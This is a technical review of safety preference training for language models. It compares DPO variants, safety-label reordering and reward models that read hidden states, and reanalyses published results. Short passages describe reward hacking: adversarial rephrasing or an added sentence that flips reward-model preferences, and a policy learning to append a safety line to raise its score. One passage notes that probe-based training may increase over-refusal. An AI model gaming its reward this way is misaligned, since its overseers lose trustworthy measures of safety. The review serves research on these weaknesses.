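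Soft labels do not always improve DPO. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compared several losses on a planning task with deliberately corrupted labels. With 10% of labels flipped, a model trained with ordinary DPO on hard labels won 83.0% of comparisons against a larger model, while one trained with conservative DPO on soft labels won 73.4%. With 30% flipped, they won 79.6% and 70.6%. One likely reason is that the conservative loss stops a margin from growing, or reduces it, even when the preferred response is better. An alternative loss that makes smaller updates on uncertain pairs, but sets no finite target, produced win rates of 84.3% with 10% flipped and 81.1% with 30%. The task was unrelated to safety, but the result suggests that Deng and colleagues' gains need not come from the conservative loss. Mistral's online method applies the same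 kind of weighted loss to fresh responses.

### Weighting pairs by how likely the policy is to write them

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) takes another approach to distribution shift, keeping every label but changing how much each pair counts. It starts from a thought experiment in which a developer repeatedly samples two responses from the current policy and keeps them only if the stored dataset already contains that pair with a label. Over many draws, each pair would appear in proportion to the product of the two responses' probabilities under the policy. WPO gets this effect without sampling by multiplying each pair's DPO loss by a weight for each response.

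The probabilities of long responses are too small to use as weights. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is 0.9. They also divide each token's probability by the value expected for a token sampled from the policy at that point, so that the policy's own responses get a weight near 1 even on prompts where it is uncertain. The weights change as the policy changes, but they are always positive, so they never reverse a pair.

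WPO reduces the influence of responses that the policy no longer generates, but it keeps wrong labels. Deng and colleagues' method can soften or correct a label, but it gives a response the same influence whether or not the policy still generates it. The two methods address different problems, and a developer could combine them.

WPO's results also give a rough idea of how much adjusting stored data can achieve. They were measured by win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length.

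| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored pairs | 20.6% | 28.2% |
| WPO on stored pairs | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| DPO with the policy's own responses added | 37.9% | 44.2% |
| WPO with the policy's own responses added | 42.0% | 45.8% |

Reweighting gained 3.8 points for Mistral and 5.6 for Llama-3, while adding the policy's own responses gained 17.3 and 16.0. New labels may account for part of the larger gains, and these are helpfulness results, but they suggest that adjusted stored pairs are a poor replacement for fresh ones when the stored responses came from other models. Deng and colleagues start from the policy's own samples, so their stored pairs should be less out of date. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that WPO's weights do not correctly turn off-policy data into on-policy data, but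 reports that they consistently improved on DPO.

### Reordering by safety labels

A simpler way to reorder pairs is to use safety labels that the dataset already contains. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start with pairs ranked by helpfulness, in which each response also has a label of safe or unsafe. They apply three rules before training:

- If the preferred response is safe, keep the pair as it is.
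- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
- If both are unsafe, drop the pair.

If annotators found the instructions (D) more helpful than the curt refusal (B), SafeDPO would swap that pair. It would keep a pair in which they preferred the helpful refusal (A) to B, and drop a pair that compared D with another set of instructions.

The rules follow from giving every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity. The optimal policy then never generates one, and a safe response is preferred to an unsafe one with certainty. Kim, Kim and colleagues prove that DPO on the reordered pairs has the same loss as DPO under this reward. They also subtract a constant from the margin of each safe-versus-unsafe pair, which makes the updates on these pairs larger. With a constant of 2, the first update is about 1.8 times as large as in ordinary DPO. The optimum doesn't change, because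 its margin for such a pair is already infinite.

Dropping pairs of two unsafe responses is consistent with the evidence in *Unintentional Unalignment* that training on such pairs can lower refusal rates. Keeping pairs of two safe responses is a compromise, because when Xu and colleagues removed such pairs, their model became safer but much less helpful.

*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) derives the same rules from a finite penalty for unsafe responses. If the instructions beat the curt refusal by 1.5 on helpfulness and the penalty is 5, the refusal leads by 3.5 and the pair should be swapped. With a penalty of 1, the instructions would still lead by 0.5. Since helpfulness gaps are bounded, a large enough penalty reverses every such pair. Putting a very large penalty directly into the loss makes training unstable, so *BSO* swaps and drops pairs first and then uses a moderate penalty.

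They show that SafeDPO is one member of a family of losses with the same optimum. In SafeDPO, the size of an update levels off when the policy strongly favours the unsafe response. With their preferred loss, the update keeps growing, so the worst mistakes produce the largest updates.

SafeDPO and BSO reorder each pair once, before training, using a fixed safety label that overrides a judgement based on helpfulness. Deng and colleagues' method instead recomputes a graded score for every batch, which can show how much safer one response is but also introduces the reward model's errors. SafeDPO doesn't need a reward model, but it does need labelled responses, so a developer who samples from a new policy would need a judge to label them.

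Reordering by safety labels does not avoid likelihood displacement. *Suan* (2026) attributes the problem to how most of these losses make each update depend on the difference between the gradients for the two responses. SafeDPO's equivalence proof also requires the reference model to give safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt. That minimum can be arbitrarily small, so a model that refuses once in a trillion responses satisfies the assumption, even though sampling would almost never produce a refusal to train on.

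## Reward models that read a language model's hidden states

The quality of the safety score limits how good the re-ranking can be. Most of the methods described so far get this score from a text reward model, a separate language model that reads the response as text. Deng and colleagues instead compute it from the policy's own hidden states.

### Why hidden states might reveal safety

Llama-2-7B computes a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for every token at each of its 32 layers. According to the linear representation hypothesis, such a vector is roughly a weighted sum of directions, each of which stands for one feature of the text:

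h ≈ s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + s_n a_n

Here a₁ is the direction for the first feature and s₁ is that feature's strength in the text so far. If safety is one of the features, a linear probe should recover its strength with a fitted weighted sum, w · h + b, like the one in Wang and colleagues' classifier.

A feature that distinguishes a refusal from a set of instructions helps a language model predict the text that follows, because the two continue differently. The model may also represent a response as unsafe and still write it. *Q-Probe* (Li, Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that pretrained models usually judge answers better than they write them. Using hidden states for safety training depends on this gap, because they come from the same model that still gives harmful answers.

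Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, tested whether a linear classifier could tell Llama-3.1-8B's correct solutions to mathematics problems from its incorrect ones by their hidden states alone. On 3,000 problems, the classifier was right about 80% of the time at every layer. The model solves roughly half of such problems, so guessing would do little better than 50%.

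To examine safety, Deng and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They plotted 600 samples from Llama-2-7B at each of four layers, and the safe and unsafe responses had visibly different distributions. This doesn't prove that the direction separating them encodes safety. In the paper's examples from models without safety training, unsafe responses tend to be longer and more complex than safe ones, so a probe could do fairly well from length alone.

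### Size, training and running costs

A text reward model also ends in a linear calculation. For *SAFER*, a study of the internal features of reward models, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) built theirs in the usual way, by replacing a language model's output layer with one that produces a single number. Training then adjusts that layer and the billions of weights beneath it. Training a probe adjusts only the final calculation, so the probe can use features that the language model already computes but cannot create new ones.

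Probes are therefore very small. Probes for all of Llama-2-7B's layers, one per layer, have about 131,000 weights in total, compared with 7 to 13 billion for the text reward models that Guo and colleagues used as baselines. Li and colleagues trained a probe with 4,096 weights in a few seconds, while even a lightweight form of fine-tuning took several hours.

A probe also takes less compute to run than a text reward model, which has to process every response again after the policy has written it. Li and colleagues estimate that this roughly doubles the compute per sample when the reward model is as large as the policy. A probe adds almost no compute if the hidden states are already available, as they are in DPO training, where the policy has to process both responses in each pair to compute the loss. A response that another model wrote still has to be run through the policy once.

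A probe works only with the model it was trained on, and the developer needs access to that model's internals. Li and colleagues tried to work around this by scoring GPT-3.5's programs with hidden states from Code Llama 70B. Selecting from 48 samples raised the share of correct programs from 65% to 69%. With a smaller Code Llama model and a probe on its own hidden states, the share rose from 29% to 46%. GPT-3.5 had less room to improve, so using another model's hidden states may explain only part of the difference.

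### Q-Probe

Q-Probe is an early form of the idea and doesn't change the language model. The model writes k responses, the probe gives each a score Q, and the system picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(Q/β). Li and colleagues prove that as k grows, the distribution of chosen responses converges to the optimal policy π\* from the derivation of DPO, with Q as the reward. Given enough samples, a probe and a frozen model can therefore replace KL-penalised training, but every answer requires k samples.

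For preference data, the probe was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on about 40,000 pairs from three datasets, one of them Anthropic's. Setting β to zero then turned the procedure into ordinary best-of-48 sampling. GPT-4 compared the answers of a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with the responses the datasets marked as preferred.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, one response | 37.9% |
| DPO | 45.0% |
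| Q-Probe, best of 48 | 50.1% |
| KTO, another preference-training method | 51.5% |
| KTO followed by Q-Probe | 55.0% |
| Perfect choice among the 48 | 91.6% |

The comparison favours the probe, which chose from 48 responses while the DPO model generated only one. The last row shows that the probe gained about 12 of the 54 points that a perfect selector would have gained. More training data would not have helped much, because the results levelled off at around 20% of the available pairs. Probes with two or three layers did worse than the linear one because they overfitted.

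The choice of loss also mattered in a separate experiment on programming problems. When Li and colleagues trained the probe to predict whether each program was correct, it partly learned which problems were hard, which does not help in choosing between two answers to the same problem. A loss that compared answers to the same problem raised the success rate from 40% to 46%. With the weaker losses, choosing among more samples made the results slightly worse, a mild sign that selecting too strongly on a probe's scores can reduce performance.

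The same fault would be serious in safety training. A probe trained on single responses could learn to recognise harmful requests, and would give a refusal and harmful instructions nearly the same low score. The Bradley–Terry loss avoids this because any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels, as Z(x) does in DPO.

### One probe per layer

Deng and colleagues call their reward model a hybrid because it combines a probe from every layer. Each probe is a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Its output is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other, and its magnitude grows with distance from the boundary. A softmax gate assigns the layers positive weights that add to 1, and the reward is the weighted sum of the probes' outputs. If three layers gave a response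 scores of 0.9, 0.2 and −0.1, and the gate weighted them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the reward would be 0.54 + 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.59.

To train it, they run each labelled response through the policy together with its prompt and keep the hidden state of the last token at every layer. The last token is a natural choice because it is the only one whose hidden state can draw on the whole response. They then minimise

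−log σ(R_c − R_r − μ)

where R_c and R_r are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses and μ is a margin, which they set to 1. This is the ordinary reward-model loss with a handicap. A gap of 1 now incurs the same loss that a gap of 0 would without the margin, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart for longer.

The margin is a poor match for the soft labels in the next stage. At α = 7.5, a pair with a gap of 1 gets a label confidence of σ(7.5), or 0.9994, which is practically a hard label. Confidence drops below 0.9 only when the gap is under 0.29. If most of the policy's own samples had gaps as large as the margin, the method would behave much like ordinary DPO, apart from its finite targets. The share of pairs with small gaps would show how much the soft labels affect training.

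### Testing the hybrid reward

The simplest test of a reward model is whether the responses it selects in best-of-n sampling are safer. Selection with the hybrid reward reduced the share of unsafe responses from 41.1% to 25.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 26.1% to 14.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three benchmarks and two judges.

Deng and colleagues also compared the last-token design with one that averages the hidden states of all tokens. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses from Llama-2-7B.

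| Benchmark | Judge | No selection | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red-team prompts | Llama Guard 2 | 32.5 | 18.7 | 31.6 |
| Anthropic red-team prompts | MD-Judge | 56.6 | 35.7 | 59.0 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Llama Guard 2 | 31.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 |
| Do-Not-Answer | MD-Judge | 22.2 | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| Salad-Bench | Llama Guard 2 | 35.2 | 17.7 | 43.4 |
| Salad-Bench | MD-Judge | 68.3 | 43.4 | 77.3 |
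| Real-Toxic-Prompt | Llama Guard 2 | 16.4 | 9.5 | 13.2 |
| Real-Toxic-Prompt | MD-Judge | 65.9 | 42.3 | 53.5 |

Using the last token did better than averaging in seven of the eight rows. On Salad-Bench, averaging did worse than picking a response at random, which would leave the rate at 68.3% under MD-Judge. The rate rose to 77.3%, so the averaged score tended to favour unsafe responses. The paper's explanation is that averaging mixes in too much irrelevant information. This is plausible, but it would account for a useless score rather than a reversed one. Shi and colleagues found a smaller advantage of the same kind when their method for cleaning safety data learned from the last token of each sentence rather than from every token.

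The benefit of combining layers is less clear. Deng and colleagues compared the hybrid with the last layer alone, but they contradict themselves. They report more unsafe responses with the last layer, then in the next paragraph call the hybrid strictly worse. In Guo and colleagues' work on reasoning, a reward model that read four layers of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 74.5% accuracy on three benchmarks, against 74.6% for one that read all of them, so a few well-chosen layers may be enough.

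The most informative test compares the hybrid with a 7-billion-parameter text reward model trained on the same dataset. Both chose from eight responses per prompt, of which 33.4% were unsafe on average. The hybrid's top choices were unsafe 20.8% of the time and the text model's 16.2%. By reading the score from hidden states, the hybrid achieved about three-quarters of the text model's improvement with a tiny fraction of the trained weights. When each chose the best four of eight, the unsafe rates were nearly equal, at 27.3% for the hybrid and 26.8% for the text model.

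### LEGEND: measuring how much safer one response is

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LEGEND*, use hidden states to improve the training data for an ordinary text reward model rather than to replace that model. They start from a dataset that already records which response in each pair is better, and they use the hidden states to estimate by how much. The estimate becomes the margin μ in the same loss that the hybrid reward uses, except that μ now varies from pair to pair.

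The first step is to find a direction for safety. Feng and colleagues took harmful requests from AdvBench and paired each with a harmful answer from an annotator model and a harmless answer from a template, such as "I cannot answer that". The annotator was a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions but not to refuse. The researchers subtracted the harmful answer's last-token hidden state from the harmless answer's, averaged the differences over all requests, and scaled the result to length 1.

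Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers and there are two requests. For the first request, the harmless answer's hidden state is (5, 4) and the harmful answer's is (1, 1), a difference of (4, 3). For the second, they are (3, 6) and (1, 1), a difference of (2, 5). The average difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the safety direction, (0.6, 0.8).

The second step is to project the difference between the two responses in each preference pair onto this direction. Let the four responses to the identity-card request be at A = (4, 5), B = (0, 8), C = (2, 2) and D = (1, 1). Subtracting the instructions (D) from the helpful refusal (A) gives (3, 4), and the projection is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

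| Pair | Difference | Distance | Projection | Margin with three bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over D | (3, 4) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| C over D | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2/3 |
| A over B | (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 1/3 |

The two refusals, A and B, are as far apart as A and D, but A and B do not differ along the safety direction. A method that used plain distance would give both pairs the same margin.

The last column shows the third step, binning. Feng and colleagues sort the pairs by projection, divide them into bins of equal size, and give each bin a margin, which ranges from 1/3 to 1 if there are three bins. This suppresses noise in the projections but discards their scale. The pair A over B gets a margin of 1/3 although the two refusals are equally safe. In a dataset where every pair differed only slightly, the top third would still get a margin of 1.

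### What the margins add

The experiments compared LEGEND with an ensemble, which trains several reward models on the dataset and averages the score gaps they assign to each pair. The table shows the average gain in accuracy over training without margins, in percentage points, for four reward models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters. "Harmless" is a set of harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF, and "Safe-RLHF" is a 10,000-pair sample of PKU-SafeRLHF.

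| Source of margins | Harmless | Safe-RLHF | Annotation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of one | +0.81 | +1.52 | 24–92 minutes |
| Ensemble of two | +1.23 | +1.17 | 48–184 minutes |
| Ensemble of three | +1.89 | +2.62 | 72–276 minutes |
| LEGEND | +2.05 | +2.34 | 21–23 minutes |

LEGEND matched the ensemble of three in much less time. When Feng and colleagues added three Qwen models, the gains shrank to 1.28 and 1.63 points for LEGEND and to 1.46 and 1.95 for the ensemble. LEGEND's gain over training without margins was statistically significant, but the difference between LEGEND and the ensemble was not.

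The size of that gain looks less certain after the ablations, in which Feng and colleagues varied the number of bins and tried Llama-2-13B as the annotator. The figures are again average gains in points over the four original reward models.

| Margins | Harmless, 7B annotator | Harmless, 13B annotator | Safe-RLHF, 7B annotator | Safe-RLHF, 13B annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | +0.67 | −0.12 | −1.04 | −0.39 |
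| Projection, no bins | +1.39 | +1.45 | +0.27 | +0.90 |
| 3 bins | +0.07 | +1.49 | +1.69 | −0.61 |
| 5 bins | +1.30 | +1.17 | +1.99 | +0.57 |
| 7 bins | +1.21 | +1.52 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| 10 bins | +2.05 | +1.36 | +2.34 | −0.11 |

Projection helped in all four columns, which supports the basic idea. The number of bins had an erratic effect. On Safe-RLHF with the 7B annotator, five bins gained 2 points, seven gained nothing and ten gained 2.3. There is no obvious reason why seven bins should do worse than five or ten, so much of this variation is probably noise. The main results use ten bins, the best setting for the 7B annotator on both datasets, so they may be somewhat inflated.

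LEGEND's margins agreed modestly with human judgements. Three annotators rated 100 pairs from each dataset as negligibly, slightly or distinctly different. LEGEND's margins, sorted into three levels, matched their majority rating for 47% of the Harmless pairs and 46% of the Safe-RLHF pairs. Chance alone would produce about 34% and 38%, given how often LEGEND and the annotators used each level. The ensemble did no better than chance, at 29% and 30%.

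On Safe-RLHF, LEGEND's margins had almost no correlation with the ensemble's (−0.08), yet both improved the reward models by similar amounts. The two methods may capture different useful information, or almost any margin may help a little by making training push the scores further apart. The poor results without projection are evidence against the second explanation, and a test with the margins shuffled randomly among the pairs could show which explanation is right.

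### SWIFT and Activation Reward Models

Guo and colleagues' method, SWIFT, scores every token of a solution to a reasoning problem. For each token, it joins the hidden states from all layers into one vector, from which it computes a reward and a weight between 0 and 1. The solution's score is the weighted average of the token rewards. Averaging over tokens failed for Deng and colleagues, but SWIFT learns how much weight to give each token. The highest and lowest contributions to its score often come from numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "answer".

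SWIFT, which has about 270,000 weights when used with Llama-3.1-8B, raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 47.2% to 62.6% by choosing among 64 solutions. The best text reward model in the comparison reached 53.4%. SWIFT's training labels are easy to produce because a program can compare each solution's final answer with the known one. Safety has no such answer key, so these results don't show that a safety probe could also outperform text reward models.

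*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that needs few labelled examples. It uses up to 130 of them to record the average activity of selected attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens), then inserts those averages when the model judges a new response. The reward is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the response meets the criteria. The method doesn't change the model's weights, but it doesn't save computation either, because every score requires a full pass through the model.

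The results on safety were mixed. On the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, a Qwen model scored 78.0% with steering and 80.0% with eight examples in its prompt instead. A LLaVA model scored 71.0% with steering and 58.7% with eight examples. Steering did much better at resisting a known bias towards longer answers. When the wrong answer was deliberately made longer, the Qwen model chose the right answer 78.4% of the time with steering and 8.7% with eight examples, although the steered version had been given 80 examples in which the wrong answer was lengthened in the same way.

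### Where the labels come from

A probe needs labelled examples to learn which responses are safe. Deng and colleagues train theirs on PKU-SafeRLHF, for which 28 human annotators labelled responses with help from GPT-4. The probe then labels the policy's new samples, so no person has to. Its labels still depend on human judgement, and any consistent error in the original labels can pass into the probe and then into the policy.

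LEGEND needs no human labels to find its safety direction, because the template guarantees that one answer in each pair is a refusal. It still relies on human labels for the more important decision of which response is better, and those labels can be wrong. In one published example, a user asks for a senator's home address, and the dataset marks "Sure, what's your question?" as the chosen response and a refusal as the rejected one. LEGEND assigned this pair a margin of 0.0, so training pushes the two scores apart less, but the reward model still learns to prefer the wrong response. LEGEND could send a pair with a negative projection back to a person or swap its labels, but it doesn't.

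Shi and colleagues' experiments on about 102,000 safety pairs show how much a few bad labels can matter. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a reward model's hidden states. This network represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in their case 64 out of 16,384. They looked for features much more active in chosen responses than in rejected ones, or the reverse, and had GPT-4o rate how closely each was related to safety. They kept 32 features and used them to score every pair.

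Reversing the labels of the highest-scoring 0.5% of pairs (about 500) cut a 1-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions from 92.3% to 83.1%. Reversing the same number of randomly chosen pairs did not lower accuracy. Filtering by score can also improve a dataset. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% for this model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for a 3-billion-parameter one. Removing more gave smaller gains, presumably because it discarded useful borderline cases along with the mistakes.

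These methods still need human labels, but fewer of them. Li and colleagues needed a fifth of the available pairs, and *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* needed 130 examples. When so few labels determine the score, checking them all carefully is more important and takes less work.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Both safety studies had trouble with Llama-2-13B. Selection with the hybrid reward reduced its share of unsafe responses only from 38.4% to 36.3%, and two of the six benchmark results got worse. Yet Deng and colleagues had found that safe and unsafe responses were more clearly separated in this model's hidden states than in the 7B model's. Their remark that larger models are not necessarily less toxic doesn't explain why the probe was worse at choosing among the larger model's responses. Selection requires the probe to rank several responses to the same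 prompt, and a plot of hidden states shows only how the two groups differ on average.

LEGEND's trouble with the 13B model was less consistent. As an annotator, the 13B model was clearly worse than the 7B model on Safe-RLHF with ten bins, but it was better on Harmless with three bins, seven bins or none. Feng and colleagues observe that the 13B model's projections cluster more tightly, which makes similar pairs harder to tell apart. Both studies compared model sizes only within the Llama-2 family, so the problem may be specific to this model and not general to larger ones. A developer would need to test the probe on each new policy, even when the hidden states look well separated.

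Reward models trained with LEGEND's margins sometimes chose harmless but irrelevant answers in best-of-n tests with 32 or 64 samples. This may be partly because the harmless examples LEGEND uses to find its direction are all stock refusals. The direction may therefore partly measure whether a response avoids engaging with the request. A good answer to a sensitive but legitimate question would then score poorly, and DPO on such scores could increase over-refusal.

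Small changes in wording can also reverse a reward model's preference. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested text reward models on harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF that the models had ranked correctly. The researchers had GPT-4o rephrase the words that most influenced the scores, without changing the meaning, and repeated this up to 15 times. This reversed the preferences of three standard models on 38% to 53% of the pairs. Adding a sentence calling the worse response safe and another calling the better response potentially harmful reversed the preference on 33% to 76% of pairs.

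These rates come from a deliberate search, so ordinary rephrasing would overturn far fewer rankings. The models had ranked only 53% to 64% of the pairs correctly to begin with, and some of those correct rankings were probably lucky guesses that were easy to overturn. But preference training favours high-scoring responses, so a policy could learn to add a closing line about safety if the reward model scores responses higher for having one.

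Nobody in these studies ran the same attack on a linear probe. A probe has far fewer weights to overfit with, but it depends on features that the language model learned for other purposes and cannot make them more robust. One result suggests hidden states contain little sign of an attack. Classifiers that read them directly told rephrased pairs from the originals only 51% to 56% of the time in the three standard models, compared with 50% for guessing. With features from a sparse autoencoder, accuracy rose to between 92% and 95%, though for one of the models it fell from 95% to 73% when a different language model did the rephrasing. The classifiers used hidden states averaged over tokens, which also did badly in Deng and colleagues' tests, so last-token states might work better.

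Wang and colleagues found that models became less safe when a linear classifier could separate the chosen and rejected responses almost perfectly. Their finding and Deng and colleagues' can both be true, because they concern different data and classifiers, although a linear probe might seem to select the pairs that Wang and colleagues warn against, since it favours responses that differ along one direction. In Wang and colleagues' worst datasets, a response's label could be inferred from who wrote it, whereas in Deng and colleagues' pairs the policy writes both responses.

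Wang and colleagues' classifier also had to separate all the chosen responses from all the rejected ones with a single threshold, while a probe only has to rank the responses to each prompt. Suppose that the chosen and rejected responses score 0.9 and 0.6 for one prompt, and 0.4 and 0.1 for another. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but no threshold separates the chosen from the rejected, because the rejected 0.6 is higher than the chosen 0.4. The danger returns if the probe relies on something superficial, such as favouring short responses. The chosen response in every pair would then be the shorter one, and the policy could satisfy the labels by writing shorter answers. Running Wang and colleagues' classifier on probe-selected pairs would show whether this happens.

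Optimising a policy against a probe can make the probe less accurate, because training changes the policy's hidden states and favours responses that the probe overrates. Deng and colleagues update the probe on every batch, which deals with the change in hidden states. Suppose the hidden states of safe and unsafe responses initially differ by (1, 0), and training changes this difference to (0.6, 0.8). The gap measured by a fixed probe with weights (1, 0) would shrink from 1 to 0.6, but an updated probe could recover the full gap.

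The update does little about overrated responses, because it keeps training the probe on its own original ranking. After one epoch, 20.2% of the policy's samples were unsafe, compared with 12.0% of the hybrid's top choices and 7.0% of the text reward model's. The hybrid achieved 62% of the text model's reduction in unsafe responses, down from 73% before training. That decline is small enough to be chance, but it is also what one would expect if the probe were slowly losing accuracy. Mixing human-labelled pairs into each update would check the probe against labels it didn't produce, but would require running those extra responses through the current policy.

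## Measured safety gains and costs of the combined method

The hybrid reward picks somewhat worse responses than a text reward model does, but it could still be the better choice if the trained policy ends up almost as safe and the whole procedure uses much less computation. Deng and colleagues report safety close to that of online DPO for about one three-hundredth of the computation. Their data show a real but uneven gain in safety. The saving is much smaller than they report, because they leave out nearly all the computation used for the method's own sampling.

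### The main experiment

Deng and colleagues used three models that had not gone through safety training: Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared six conditions:

- the base model
- supervised fine-tuning
- ordinary DPO on stored preference pairs
- best-of-n sampling from the base model, with the hybrid reward choosing the response
- the re-ranked method, which samples once and then updates the label confidence in every batch
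- online DPO, in which the policy writes eight new responses per prompt in every epoch and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scores them

Each model answered harmful prompts from Anthropic's red-team data, Do-Not-Answer and Salad-Bench. Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge labelled every answer, which gives six unsafe-response rates per condition. The table shows the published averages in per cent, followed by the true mean of the six rates in brackets where the two differ by more than rounding.

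| Condition | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.1 | 38.4 | 26.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.0 | 22.4 (25.6) |
| DPO | 25.7 | 25.7 | 10.8 |
| Best-of-n with hybrid reward | 25.1 | 36.3 | 14.4 |
| Re-ranked method | 21.4 | 24.6 | 5.9 (7.2) |
| Online DPO | 17.1 | 22.6 | 4.8 |

The re-ranked method has a lower average than DPO for all three models. For Llama-2-7B, its average is about halfway between those of DPO and online DPO. For Llama-2-13B, it is a third of the way from DPO to online DPO, but DPO did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning on that model, and the re-ranked method beats fine-tuning by only 0.3 points. Deng and colleagues conclude that the method scales to larger models, but that difference is too small to support the conclusion.

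The individual rates show where the gains are. SG stands for Llama Guard 2 and MJ for MD-Judge.

| Model and training | Anthropic, SG | Anthropic, MJ | Do-Not-Answer, SG | Do-Not-Answer, MJ | Salad-Bench, SG | Salad-Bench, MJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 17.5 | 29.5 | 28.0 | 9.7 | 27.3 | 42.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, re-ranked | 13.7 | 27.6 | 25.3 | 10.8 | 18.0 | 32.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, online | 6.9 | 26.6 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 13.5 | 38.9 |
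| Llama-2-13B, DPO | 20.4 | 39.1 | 24.2 | 10.2 | 22.8 | 37.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, re-ranked | 24.6 | 46.4 | 13.4 | 9.6 | 16.6 | 37.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, online | 20.0 | 36.3 | 11.7 | 4.3 | 27.1 | 36.2 |
| Qwen, DPO | 12.3 | 25.0 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 11.6 |
| Qwen, re-ranked | 3.8 | 8.8 | 9.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 11.6 |
| Qwen, online | 3.4 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 7.2 |

The re-ranked method beats DPO in ten of the eighteen comparisons, does worse in five and ties in three. Llama-2-7B improves almost everywhere. Llama-2-13B improves on Do-Not-Answer but becomes clearly less safe on Anthropic's prompts, where it also does worse than the fine-tuned model (19.4% and 36.4%).

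### The error in the Qwen results

The six printed rates for the re-ranked Qwen model average 7.2%, so either the published average of 5.9% or at least one of the rates is wrong. The two Salad-Bench rates may have been copied from the plain DPO row, since they match it to the decimal under both judges. If the published average and the other four rates are right, the Salad-Bench rates should add up to 9.6, slightly less than the 10.0 for online DPO, but the printed ones add up to 17.5. However, the first Salad-Bench rate is also 5.9, so the published average could equally have been copied from it by mistake.

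The method beats DPO on Qwen by 4.9 points with the published average and by 3.6 with the recomputed one. The recomputed average weakens the claim that the method nearly matches online DPO, because the gap between them grows from 1.1 points to 2.4. Without Salad-Bench, the averages are about 12% for DPO, 6.5% for the re-ranked method and 4.8% for online DPO. All of the re-ranked method's gain over DPO in that comparison comes from Anthropic's prompts, because it did slightly worse than DPO on Do-Not-Answer.

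These figures come from the June 2025 revision of the paper. The conference's archive, the ACL Anthology, lists a second version of the conference paper, which is worth checking before reusing them.

### How close it comes to online DPO

For the Llama models, the measured benefit of online DPO over re-ranking depends on the judge. Averaged over the three sets of prompts, Llama Guard 2 labelled 19.0% of the re-ranked Llama-2-7B's responses unsafe and 9.7% of the online model's, about half as many. MD-Judge labelled 23.7% and 24.5% unsafe, respectively, so by its labels online DPO brought no further reduction.

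For Llama-2-13B, the judges disagree in the opposite direction. The re-ranked model does slightly better than the online one under Llama Guard 2 (18.2% against 19.6%). Under MD-Judge it is the worst of the trained models, at 31.1%, compared with 28.9% for DPO, 28.3% for fine-tuning and 25.6% for online DPO. Averaging the two judges' results hides this disagreement. Qwen is the only model for which both judges rank DPO, the re-ranked method and online DPO in the same order.

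Online DPO is a strong comparison but not the theoretical upper bound that Deng and colleagues call it, since their re-ranked method beat it on two of the eighteen rates. Online DPO also uses fresh responses and scores them with a more accurate reward model, so the gap between the two methods does not measure how much distribution shift remains after re-ranking. Measuring that would require running online DPO with the hybrid reward model, or re-ranking with the 7-billion-parameter one.

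### How much of the gain comes from re-ranking

The re-ranked method differs from the DPO baseline both in using soft labels and in training on the policy's own responses, scored by the hybrid reward, instead of the dataset's stored pairs. A second experiment on Llama-2-7B helps to separate the effects of these two changes. Deng and colleagues ran DPO and other preference-training methods first on stored data and then on data built with the hybrid reward, without the changing label confidence.

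KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, which gives every pair the same finite target margin. SimPO doesn't use a reference model. The table shows average unsafe-response rates as percentages.

| Training method | Stored data | Data built with the hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.7 | 22.8 |
| IPO | 28.6 | 22.8 |
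| KTO | 29.6 | 26.0 |
| SimPO | 28.2 | not reported |
| Full re-ranked method | – | 21.4 |

All three methods tested on both stored and new data did better with the new data, by 2.9 to 5.8 points. This is good evidence that the hybrid reward produces useful labels. But ordinary DPO with hard labels achieves most of the full method's gain when trained on the new pairs. Of the 4.4 points separating the full method from DPO on stored data, the new pairs account for about 2.9 and the label confidence for about 1.5. The gain from label confidence also varies by benchmark. DPO on the new pairs did much better than the full method on Do-Not-Answer (16.1% against 25.3% under Llama Guard 2) but worse on the other two benchmarks.
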